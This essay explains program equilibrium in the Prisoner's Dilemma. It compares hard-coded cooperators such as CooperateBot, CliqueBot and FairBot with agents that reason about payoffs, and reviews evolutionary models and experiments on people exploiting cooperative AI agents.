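# Hard-coded cooperation and reasoned cooperation between software agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

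## The Prisoner's Dilemma when programs play it

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story, in which a prosecutor separately tempts two prisoners to confess. The game has since become a standard model for situations in which self-interested parties all end up worse off because they fail to cooperate.

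Software agents can face the same dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined two programmers who must each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each would rather keep their own space closed and use the other's. Suppose each programmer lets a program decide. A designer who wants that program to cooperate can hard-code cooperation, hard-code a condition that the other program must meet first, or build an agent that works out whether cooperating serves its own goals. These designs get different payoffs, which depend heavily on the opponent.

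### The payoffs

Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Other payoffs ranked in the same order would produce the same dilemma. Grim (1997) also requires that mutual cooperation give each player a higher payoff than the average of the two payoffs when one player defects and the other cooperates. Here that average is 2.5, so two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

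If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. Row can work this out from its own payoffs alone, without predicting Column's move.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, because either player gains 2 by switching from mutual cooperation, and when only one player cooperates, that player gains 1 by switching. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists another argument for defecting, that it guarantees at least 1 while cooperating might bring 0.

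All of these arguments compare a player's two options while holding the other player's move fixed. This is reasonable when the other player cannot learn anything about the choice beforehand, but not when programs can read each other's code.

### Submitting programs instead of moves

In a program game, each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input, runs, and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the players collect their payoffs from the table above. The programs still move simultaneously, since neither sees the other's output. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that the same program or another one can read and compare.

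The Prisoner's Dilemma changes when programs play it because they can read each other's source code. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that delegating to a program changes nothing by itself, since a program that loops ten times and then cooperates is just a slow way of cooperating. But a program with access to its opponent's code can make its move depend on anything in that code. His deliberately silly example, which the rules allow but nobody has a reason to submit, is a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a" and otherwise defects.

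The fifth-letter example is enough to refute the dominance argument. Against a program that cooperates only if the fifth letter of its opponent's text is "a", the best reply is a program that has an "a" there and defects, which earns 5. A program that defects and has another letter there earns 1. If the opponent's program tests for a "b" instead, the best reply needs a "b" there. No program can have both letters in the same place, so no single program is the best reply to every opponent. Once both texts are fixed, defecting still earns 1 or 2 more than cooperating, but the players are choosing texts, and that choice can change what the other program does.

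The rules must also handle programs that never finish. Two programs that each try to simulate the other would run forever. Howard limits the running time or the number of program steps. Tennenholtz uses a small programming language without loops, in which every program halts. For richer languages, he requires that a program reach an action whatever the other player submits. A player who submits a faulty program receives a large penalty.

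In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer offer the program game as a model of AI agents, of institutions that are transparent to each other, and of commitments. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities and publishes the system's code so that they can respond to it. He acknowledges that the effect disappears if the charity publishes nothing. Transparency, meaning how much each program can learn about the other before acting, ranges from nothing to the full source code, and the basic theory assumes that each program can read the other's full source code.

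### Program equilibrium and exploitability

Write *u*₁(*p*, *q*) for player 1's expected payoff when player 1 submits program *p* and player 2 submits *q*, and *u*₂(*p*, *q*) for player 2's. The pair (*p*, *q*) is a program equilibrium if

- *u*₁(*p*′, *q*) ≤ *u*₁(*p*, *q*) for every program *p*′ that player 1 could submit instead, and
- *u*₂(*p*, *q*′) ≤ *u*₂(*p*, *q*) for every program *q*′ that player 2 could submit instead.

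This is just a Nash equilibrium with programs in the place of moves.

Two copies of DefectBot, the program that defects against everyone, form a program equilibrium because no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. The bad outcome of the original game, mutual defection, is therefore still an equilibrium when programs play. Two copies of CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, are not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to DefectBot and earn 5 instead of 3. But Tennenholtz proved that there is at least one program equilibrium in which both sides cooperate. His proof uses a program, now usually called CliqueBot, that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The definition of program equilibrium doesn't determine which equilibrium the players would actually reach.

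The other basic property, unexploitability, belongs to a single program. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program X unexploitable if there is no program Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. In terms of the table, an unexploitable program never receives the payoff of 0, so it gets at least 1 against any opponent. This guarantee is useful, but DefectBot has it too, so the property is only interesting in a program that also cooperates with at least one opponent.

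### Three ways to build cooperation in

The simplest program receives its opponent's code, ignores it, and returns the move its designer hard-coded. The version that always cooperates is called CooperateBot.

Most people would like to be able to say "I'll cooperate if you will" in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the ordinary game has no move that corresponds to it. The sentence is also circular when both players say it, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection would each make both statements true. Tennenholtz presents program equilibrium as a way to give such sentences an exact meaning. The designer replaces "if you will" with a test that a computer can carry out on the other program. CliqueBot compares the text of the two programs, while FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Danielson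 favours a more demanding condition, under which a player cooperates if the other would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and otherwise defects.

In the remaining design, the designer lets the agent decide whether to cooperate instead of hard-coding cooperation. The agent gets the payoffs, or goals that imply them, and a way to estimate how the opponent's move relates to its own. It then picks the move it calculates to be better, and the designer has to accept that this may be defection.

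FairBot belongs in the same category as CooperateBot because neither program uses the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) to choose its action. FairBot does reason about its opponent, sometimes at great length, whereas CooperateBot does no reasoning. Barasz and colleagues define "modal agents", the family that includes FairBot, as programs whose actions depend solely on what can be proved about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler programs.

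Changing the payoffs shows the difference between hard-coded and reasoned cooperation. If mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each player 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, there would be no dilemma and both players should defect. An agent that weighs payoffs would switch to defecting, but two FairBots would still cooperate and get 1 each, because nothing in their code refers to the payoffs.

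Hard-coded cooperation follows from a rule the designer wrote in, whether or not that rule is conditional. In derived cooperation, an agent cooperates because it concludes that doing so serves its goals. Filan notes that the earliest programs in this literature don't compute expected utility, and that their rule is "just hard-coded in".

Hard-coded programs differ in how much of the reasoning they do themselves. Barasz and colleagues object to a program with a list of approved partners because all the relevant reasoning is done by whoever drew up the list. FairBot determines which opponents are safe to cooperate with, but its designer must still judge whether cooperation is worthwhile. This need not be a weakness, since a designer who has the payoffs right and knows they will not change loses nothing by leaving them out of the code.

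### Where the idea came from

Several people had the idea independently before it was named. Preston McAfee, an economist at the University of Western Ontario, worked it out in an unpublished article of 1984. Howard published the same result in 1988 and discovered McAfee's version only when his own paper was about to go to print. He credits the game theorist Ken Binmore with the initial idea of studying players who wear their Gödel numbers (integers that encode their programs) on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore himself rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Ariel Rubinstein discussed the setting in his 1998 book on bounded rationality, and in 2004 Tennenholtz named the idea "program equilibrium" and gave it a general formal treatment. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credit Howard with introducing the concept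 and Tennenholtz with formalising it further, although McAfee had worked it out before Howard published.

### One round or many

Many readers will know the Prisoner's Dilemma from a different setting, in which the same two players meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. The famous strategy there is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, with matches of 200 rounds in the first tournament and of random length in the second. According to Howard, it won almost all of them on total score, although it can never outscore its opponent in a match.

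Tit-for-tat can lose a match and still win a tournament, because a tournament adds up each program's scores across all its matches. With the payoffs used here, a program that always defects against tit-for-tat for 200 rounds scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, for a total of 204. Tit-for-tat scores 199 and narrowly loses the match. But when two tit-for-tat programs play each other, each scores 600.

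Repeating the game does not guarantee cooperation. If both players know the number of rounds, the last round is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so both defect in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round then cannot affect the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when the players are uncertain how long the game will last.

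In the one-shot game, there is no earlier move to copy and no later round in which to punish, so tit-for-tat is the same as CooperateBot. Programs have to rely on source code instead of the history of play used in Axelrod's tournaments. Howard notes that programs that read code can recognise types they have never met, whereas Axelrod's programs could recognise individuals they had met before. One entrant in Axelrod's tournament tried to recognise its own twin and needed the opponent's first 56 moves to do it, while a program with the opponent's source code can make the comparison before anyone has moved.

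### How to compare designs

Program equilibrium is too narrow a test for ranking designs, because it checks a program against one particular partner, and a designer usually doesn't know who the partner will be. Researchers also want robustness, which roughly means that cooperation should survive harmless differences between programs, such as an extra space. Oesterheld says this is still an intuition without an agreed definition.

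There is no single score for a design, so it makes sense to look at what it earns against several kinds of opponent and how much computation it needs. DefectBot gives a baseline.

| Measure | Possible results | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff against a copy of itself | 3 or 1 for a program without randomness | 1 |
| Payoff against other cooperative designs | 3 if both cooperate; otherwise 5, 1 or 0 | 1 against any that is unexploitable |
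| Payoff against defectors | 1, or 0 if exploited | 1 |
| Payoff against unconditional cooperators | 5 or 3 | 5 |
| Computing cost | from almost nothing to more than any machine could supply | almost nothing |

A program without randomness scores either 3 (both cooperate) or 1 (both defect) against its copy, because both copies receive the same input and return the same move. The row on other cooperative designs shows how robust a program is, since two programs designed to cooperate may still fail to recognise each other. The amount of computation needs its own row because the payoff table leaves it out, and under a time limit like Howard's, a program gets no benefit from reasoning it cannot finish.

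DefectBot gets the best possible result in three of the five rows, so a cooperative program can only do better in the other two. How much those two rows matter depends on which other programs are playing, and Howard warns that there may be no program that is best for every population. In a population of only CooperateBots, DefectBot scores 5 in every game, and no program can do better. Among programs that cooperate with each other and defect against DefectBot, it scores 1 per game, while they score 3 in games with each other.

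## Programs that always cooperate

CooperateBot ignores its opponent's code and always cooperates. Two CooperateBots earn 3 each with almost no computation, but they are not a program equilibrium, since either player would gain by switching to DefectBot. In fact, CooperateBot cannot be part of any program equilibrium. The best replies to it are exactly the programs that defect against it, and against such a program its owner gets 0 but could get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot.

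### What CooperateBot earns

An opponent who knows they will face CooperateBot will defect, but many opponents write their programs without knowing whom they will face. Suppose that a share *f* of these programs defect against unconditional cooperators and the rest are FairBots. The first group may include DefectBots, but also cooperative programs such as CliqueBot, which defects against any program whose source code differs from its own. The FairBots cooperate because they can easily prove that CooperateBot will. CooperateBot gets 0 against the first group and 3 against the FairBots, for an average of 3(1 − *f*).

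DefectBot earns 1 in every game, assuming that nobody in the first group cooperates with it. CooperateBot averages 3(1 − *f*), so it does better when *f* is below two thirds. The limit is that high because CooperateBot earns 2 more than DefectBot against a FairBot and only 1 less against a defector.

FairBot gets 3 from other FairBots and at least 1 from any other program, because no program can exploit it. Its average is at least 3 − 2*f*, so it never does worse than CooperateBot here.

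| Share *f* that defects against CooperateBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 9/10 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.2 |

These figures leave out the computation FairBot uses to search for proofs. If the first group consists only of DefectBots, FairBot scores exactly *f* points more per game than CooperateBot. If 0.1 points per game are then deducted for the search, FairBot still scores higher only when more than a tenth of the opponents are defectors.

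### Where unconditional cooperation is good enough

Two arguments for CooperateBot are that it needs little computation and that it cannot mistakenly defect against a cooperative partner. CliqueBot defects against a partner whose code differs from its own by an extra space, and a FairBot with a limited proof length may defect against a cooperative partner because the proof it needs is too long. Two CooperateBots cooperate even if their designers have never met and used different programming languages.

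Other programs can also easily verify that CooperateBot will cooperate. Even a FairBot with a very small budget can prove it, because CooperateBot consists of one instruction to cooperate. CooperateBot doesn't need to read the other program, so it works when only its own code is visible.

Unconditional cooperation is enough when nobody has a reason to exploit the program. An owner who runs both agents and cares only about their combined score can install CooperateBot in both, because mutual cooperation gives a total of 6, compared with 5 for one-sided defection and 2 for mutual defection. It is less obvious when this case applies. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer asks whether a network of self-driving cars is one agent or many, and whether each car should act on behalf of its owner or occupant. Having each car do so might persuade more people to adopt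 the cars, but it would bring back the conflict of interest that a single owner avoids.

Rules outside the game can have the same effect as common ownership. A fine of more than 2 points for defecting makes cooperation the better choice against a cooperator, because 5 minus the fine is then less than 3. The same fine makes cooperation better against a defector, where defecting would otherwise earn only 1 point more than cooperating. If the authorities catch only half of the defectors, the fine has to be more than 4 points. A program that weighs payoffs would also cooperate under such a fine, so hard-coding cooperation saves only computation.

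### How unconditional cooperators let defectors in

When someone exploits CooperateBot, its owner loses directly, but other players can lose as well. The evidence for this comes from evolutionary models of the repeated game, in which strategies that score well become more common and mutations occasionally introduce new ones. When two strategies score equally well, their shares of the population still change by chance, which biologists call drift.

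In a population where everyone plays tit-for-tat in matches of 200 rounds, each player scores 600 per match. A mutant that always cooperates also scores 600, so selection does not remove it, and its share can grow by drift. A rare mutant that always defects scores only 204 against tit-for-tat, but 1,000 against an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up about half of the population, the defector averages more than 600 and starts to spread.

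Defectors can invade more easily when matches are shorter. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes a set-up in which another round follows with probability δ. With the payoffs used here, defectors can invade when the share of unconditional cooperators exceeds 1 − 1/(2δ). This threshold is about 44% if a match lasts ten rounds on average, and zero if it lasts two.

In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) modelled finite populations with three strategies: always defect, tit-for-tat and always cooperate. They found that the populations can cycle indefinitely from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. The cycles occurred even though always defecting was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only one in which a player who switches alone is sure to lose by it.

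Reciprocators can protect themselves by exploiting unconditional cooperators. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) ran evolutionary simulations with many strategies that acted partly at random, and a strategy called Pavlov was unexpectedly successful. Pavlov repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, it gets 5 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating. A Pavlov player that defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator also gets 5, but it keeps defecting because the other player never retaliates. According to Nowak and Sigmund, this stops unconditional cooperators from undermining a Pavlov population and opening it to defectors.

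CooperateBots can spread in a one-shot program game even without drift. In a population of FairBots and CooperateBots, every program earns 3, but CooperateBot takes less computation to run, so designers have a reason to switch to it. If a share *c* of the programs are CooperateBots, a new DefectBot earns an average of 5*c* + (1 − *c*), or 1 + 4*c*, which is more than 3 once CooperateBots are in the majority. As DefectBots then replace other programs, the remaining FairBots earn 1 in games that would have earned them 3. Each designer who switches to CooperateBot therefore weakens the protection against DefectBots that the others rely on.

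The outcome also depends on how strategies spread. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, placed players on a network and gave them five strategies, including the four above. When players imitated one another in pairs, unconditional cooperation never survived. When players switched to whichever strategy would earn a higher payoff in their current surroundings, all five could coexist if the temptation to defect was large enough or if some players had many more neighbours than others. Designers who revise their programs may resemble either kind of player, so the models establish a risk to programs that always cooperate, but not the size of that risk.

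### Whether people exploit cooperative machines

Some of a cooperative program's opponents will be people. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which online participants in the United States played for money against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. Each participant played one game once and knew which kind of partner they had. The experiments tested whether people cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they are more willing to take advantage of machines than of people.

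In a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with 201 participants, 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with the AI. Participants expected roughly the same from both, with 59% expecting a human partner to cooperate and 52% expecting the AI to. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI.

The difference was larger in the Trust game, where players move in turn. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. Among second players whose partner had trusted them, 75% chose the equal split when the partner was a person and 34% when it was the AI. These participants already knew their partner had cooperated, so fear that the AI would be selfish cannot explain the difference.

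Karpus and colleagues also tested whether people simply like to beat machines. They used the Stag Hunt, in which a player who defects against a cooperator earns more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating. In this game, 86% of participants cooperated with people and 80% with the AI, a difference that was not significant. People took advantage of the AI when they profited from it, but mostly did not accept a lower payoff just to finish ahead of it.

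The Trust result is much stronger than the Prisoner's Dilemma result. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.028 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A two-tailed test would give about 0.055, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The Trust result would be significant by a wide margin on either test, and the researchers found it again when they repeated the game with other descriptions of the AI, including one in which it earned money for an institution.

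The AI agents in these experiments cooperated as often as human players had in the same role, so they were not CooperateBots. But the second player in the Trust game faces a partner who has already cooperated and can't retaliate, which is very close to playing against CooperateBot. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, says she expects people to exploit a robot once they realise that it will be "cooperative no matter what". She warns that self-driving cars could get stuck in side roads because nobody lets them join the traffic.

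Americans may be unusual in this respect. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 people in Japan who played the same two games with translated instructions.

| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Japan, Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% |
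| United States, second player in Trust | 75% | 34% |
| Japan, second player in Trust | 66% | 56% |

The paper's abstract describes exploitation of machines as absent in Japan, which is more than the data can support. Japanese second players also cooperated less with the AI than with humans, by ten percentage points. The difference was not significant, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence that Japan and the United States differ is stronger, at least in the Trust game. Japanese participants who exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did so, at 2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

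The difference between the countries could determine whether a designer's machine scores more by always cooperating than by ending the game. A machine that always trusts as first player gets 70 points when the second player cooperates and 0 otherwise. It would average about 24 points at the American cooperation rate of 34% and about 39 at the Japanese rate of 56%, compared with 30 for ending the game.

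Two later experiments used partners that really did cooperate all or nearly all the time. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, had Americans play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a person. All the partners were simple programs, so only the label differed. In the first of their two studies (2,053 participants), people cooperated more with a partner that always cooperated than with one that moved at random. But as the rounds went on, they cooperated less with a partner that always cooperated if they thought it was a bot.

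Harrell and Traeger then gave the participants a new partner, this time a real person. Those who had played with a supposed bot had about half the odds of cooperating with the new partner that the others had. Participants whose first partner had always cooperated treated the new partner better than those whose first partner had played at random. So an unconditional cooperator can make people more cooperative towards others, but knowing that it is a machine makes them less so. In their summary of both studies, the researchers credit tit-for-tat bots with promoting later cooperation but don't mention the bots that always cooperated.

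In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 participants play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchange messages before every round. Some were paired with language-model agents instructed to help their human partner. These agents almost always cooperated and kept their promises, and participants rated them as more trustworthy and likable than people. But participants cooperated with them significantly less than people cooperated with each other, and often agreed to cooperate and then defected.

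"Fair" agents balanced their own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for their own, and sometimes broke their promises. People cooperated with them about as much as with other people. The fair agents also differed from the helpful ones in what they wrote, so this result doesn't show that occasional defection earns respect. But it suggests that being reliably kind and able to explain itself is not enough for a machine to gain people's cooperation.

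### Building in concern for the other player

A designer can also hard-code a concern for the other player, rather than a move, and let the agent work out what to do. For example, the agent could maximise its own payoff plus *w* times the other player's payoff, where *w* is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that values both payoffs equally.

- If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5. Cooperating is better if *w* > 2/3.
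- If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. Cooperating is better if *w* > 1/4.

Cooperation is therefore dominant once the agent gives the other player's payoff more than two thirds of the weight it gives its own. This is a lot of concern for a stranger, and a larger reward for exploiting a cooperator raises the required weight. Grim's extra condition, that steady cooperation must yield more than taking turns exploiting each other, keeps the weight needed against a cooperator below 1.

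A smaller amount of concern for the other player can produce odd behaviour. An agent that gives the other player's payoff a weight of one half would exploit CooperateBot, because defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 to it and cooperating is worth 4.5. It would also let DefectBot exploit it, because cooperating with a defector is worth 2.5 to it and defecting is worth 1.5.

An agent that gives the other player's payoff a weight above two thirds plays this game exactly as CooperateBot does, and DefectBot earns 5 against it. If the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection were swapped, an agent with a weight of 0.8 would defect, while CooperateBot would still cooperate. An agent with built-in concern for the other player therefore responds to the payoffs, but it is just as exploitable as CooperateBot. Conitzer asks whether giving agents prosocial inclinations is a genuine solution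 or wishful thinking.

### Nearly aligned agents in the Traveler's Dilemma

Giving all agents nearly the same goal can fail badly as a way to avoid the problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) show this in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* with a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. Two agents each provide one part of a service and choose that part's quality, a whole number from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and people want it to be as good as possible. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equally good.

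If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, because the service loses 1 point of quality while the agent's bonus grows by 2. The other agent now gets 6, but it can get 9 by dropping to 5. The same calculation applies at every level, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 each. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms, which use only the learner's own payoff, would end up there too.

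Neither agent wants a bad service. In every outcome, each agent's payoff is within 4 points of the quality that people care about, and a finer scale with more levels can bring the agents' goals arbitrarily close to people's. In a larger version in Conitzer's slides, with qualities from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, both agents could get 111 but get 11 in equilibrium. The argument only requires a bonus more than twice the size of one step, so that an agent gains more than it loses by undercutting the other.

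Concern for the other agent helps here in a way that a nearly shared goal does not. An agent that lowers its quality from 7 to 6 gains 1 while its partner loses 3, so it won't do this if it gives its partner's payoff a weight of more than one third. Two such agents can settle on 7, but they can also get stuck at 0, because with any weight below 1 neither would want to raise its quality alone.

Hard-coding does surprisingly well in this game. Suppose one designer submits a program that always chooses 7. The best reply is to choose 6, which gives the other agent 10 and the hard-coded program 6. The other agent exploits the program, as it could exploit CooperateBot, but the program still gets three times its equilibrium payoff, and the service has a quality of 6 instead of 0.

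## Programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves

No opponent can exploit CliqueBot, because it cooperates only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own. In pseudocode:

```
input: the opponent's source code X
if X is identical to my own source code
    return cooperate
else
    return defect
```

A copy cooperates in return, and against every other program CliqueBot plays like DefectBot.

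### How a program can check for its own code

The test requires the program's own text, which the program can't simply store as a quotation. The quotation would have to contain the whole program, including the quotation itself, so it would never end.

In Tennenholtz's version, as van der Hoek and colleagues present it, the programming language provides a variable called MyProgram, which holds the text of whatever program it appears in. Without such a variable, a program can rebuild its own text from a template. Three lines of Python are enough, if `opponent` holds the other program's text and `play` makes the move:

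```
t = 't = %r\nmine = t %% t\nplay("cooperate" if opponent == mine else "defect")'
mine = t % t
play("cooperate" if opponent == mine else "defect")
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap (`%r`) where the template belongs. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, which produces exactly the three lines above. The third line compares the result with the opponent's text. The program inserts the copy while it runs, so the template never has to contain itself.

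LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call this technique "quining" in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. It relies on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, and it works in any general-purpose programming language. Howard's 1988 BASIC program did the same thing, printing "Same Program" when given a copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise.

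### Why two CliqueBots are an equilibrium

Suppose player 2 submits CliqueBot, and call its text *q*. Player 1 can submit *q* too or some other text *p*′.

- If player 1 submits *q*, both programs cooperate and player 1 gets 3.
- If player 1 submits any other *p*′, player 2's program defects. Player 1 then gets 1 if *p*′ defects, 0 if it cooperates, and something in between if it randomises.

So *u*₁(*p*′, *q*) ≤ 1 < 3 = *u*₁(*q*, *q*) for every *p*′ other than *q*. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for player 2, and (*q*, *q*) is a program equilibrium. The equilibrium is strict because a player who switches programs alone loses at least 2 points.

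The proof works because a player can't change what a program does without changing its text, so a player who switches to defecting makes the other program defect too. Similar programs can enforce many other outcomes, including unequal ones.

Two people who submit the same program are still playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, because they have separate payoffs and each could have submitted DefectBot. Howard anticipated the objection that two players with the same program are effectively one individual, which would be a serious problem if the programs were the players. CliqueBot cooperates with its copy by following its rule, whereas some reasoning agents cooperate because they have concluded that their copy will do the same.

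### Warring cliques

CliqueBot's test is far stricter than its purpose requires. The two programs defect against each other if one designer adds a space to the agreed text, or swaps the branches so that the program first checks whether the texts differ and defects if they do. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that even the two original versions would have failed to cooperate with each other, since Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory.

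Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. If a share *s* of a CliqueBot's opponents are exact copies and the rest defect against it, its average score is 3*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 2*s*. With ten equally common versions, each averages 1.2. DefectBot would average 1, so the designers gain only 0.2 by using CliqueBots, even though they all wanted to cooperate.

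A designer could strip out spaces and comments before comparing the texts, but this only handles differences the designer thought of. The designer could also add a list of approved partners. Barasz and colleagues object that this leaves the reasoning to whoever writes the list. LaVictoire and colleagues describe the practical problem that the creators of any two cooperating programs must have anticipated each other. Each creator must also make sure that the listed programs would cooperate with the new version of their own program, including its list. Two programs can't list each other's full text, because each would then have to be longer than the other. They would need a general pattern that both fit, or something like the template trick.

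These objections matter less if the players can agree on one text beforehand, or if a standards body publishes one. Nobody needs to enforce the agreement, because a player who expects the other to submit the agreed text gets 3 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. In the ordinary game, by contrast, a player who expects the other to keep a promise to cooperate gains 2 by breaking their own. Submitting the agreed text is also safe, since CliqueBot defects against any program with different code and so gets at least 1.

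I think this reply succeeds for a small number of parties who know each other.

Cooperating only with exact copies is less useful for programs that meet unfamiliar programs or whose owners update them at different times. If one owner fixes a bug, the two programs defect against each other until the other owner installs the same fix.

### Checking what the opponent does

CliqueBot could accept more partners if it compared programs' behavior instead of their source code. But no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same way. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore use a more limited approach based on model checking, a standard method for automatically testing whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a logical formula.

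They replace full programs with small decision trees. Each branch has a condition, which can refer to the past, present or future actions of any player. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit "cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates". An outcome is coherent if every action in it agrees with the conditions that the players submitted. The number of coherent outcomes depends on the pair:

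| Player 1 cooperates if and only if | Player 2 cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| player 2 cooperates | (always cooperates) | both cooperate |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates | both cooperate; both defect |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects | none |
| player 1 cooperates | player 2 cooperates | all four |

A player now gets the same results whether they write "cooperate unless the other player doesn't" or "cooperate if the other player does". Nobody can exploit a player who writes either rule, because neither rule leads to cooperation with a defector in any coherent outcome.

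The difficulty is in the second row, where two conditional cooperators meet and their conditions do not select the better outcome. Barasz and colleagues object that a method with several answers, or none, is not an algorithm that an agent could run. Van der Hoek and colleagues reply that a game can also have several Nash equilibria, or none, without discrediting the concept. This fairly defends coherence as a tool for analysing games, but a program has to return a move, so someone must still add a rule to choose between the outcomes.

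Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome if the players' decisions do not depend on each other in a circle. This result covers tit-for-tat, which looks only at past moves, but not two players who both say "I'll cooperate if you will" in a one-shot game. Checking whether a given outcome is coherent is fast, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

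### Cooperating with similar programs

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, relax CliqueBot's test in a different way. Each program receives only a number measuring how different the two programs are, without access to the other's code. A trusted mediator might provide this number. This requires much less transparency, and it suits neural networks, which cannot easily take another network of their own size as input.

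The simplest such program is a threshold policy, which cooperates if the number is at most θ and otherwise defects. When two threshold policies meet, each sees the distance between their thresholds plus some random noise:

difference seen by player *i* = |θ₁ − θ₂| + *Z*ᵢ

*Z*ᵢ is drawn separately for each player, uniformly between 0 and ε. If there were no noise and both thresholds were 0, each policy would cooperate only with an identical one, as CliqueBot does.

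Oesterheld and colleagues use payoffs of *G* + 1 for defecting against a cooperator, *G* for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. They prove that if *G* is at least 2, the game has two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, both thresholds are 0 or lower, and both players always defect. In the second, the thresholds are equal and lie above 0 but no higher than ε, and if they equal ε, both players always cooperate.

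Suppose both players start with the same threshold and player 1 lowers theirs by a small amount Δ. Player 2 sees a difference that is larger by Δ, so player 2's probability of cooperating falls by Δ/ε. Player 1 sees the same increase and also has a stricter threshold, so player 1's probability falls by 2Δ/ε. With these payoffs, a player always gains one point by defecting and *G* points if the other player cooperates. Player 1 therefore gains 2Δ/ε by defecting more often but loses *G*Δ/ε because player 2 also defects more often, so lowering the threshold doesn't benefit player 1 if *G* is at least 2. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, since it makes player 2 less likely to cooperate and leaves player 1's own probability unchanged.

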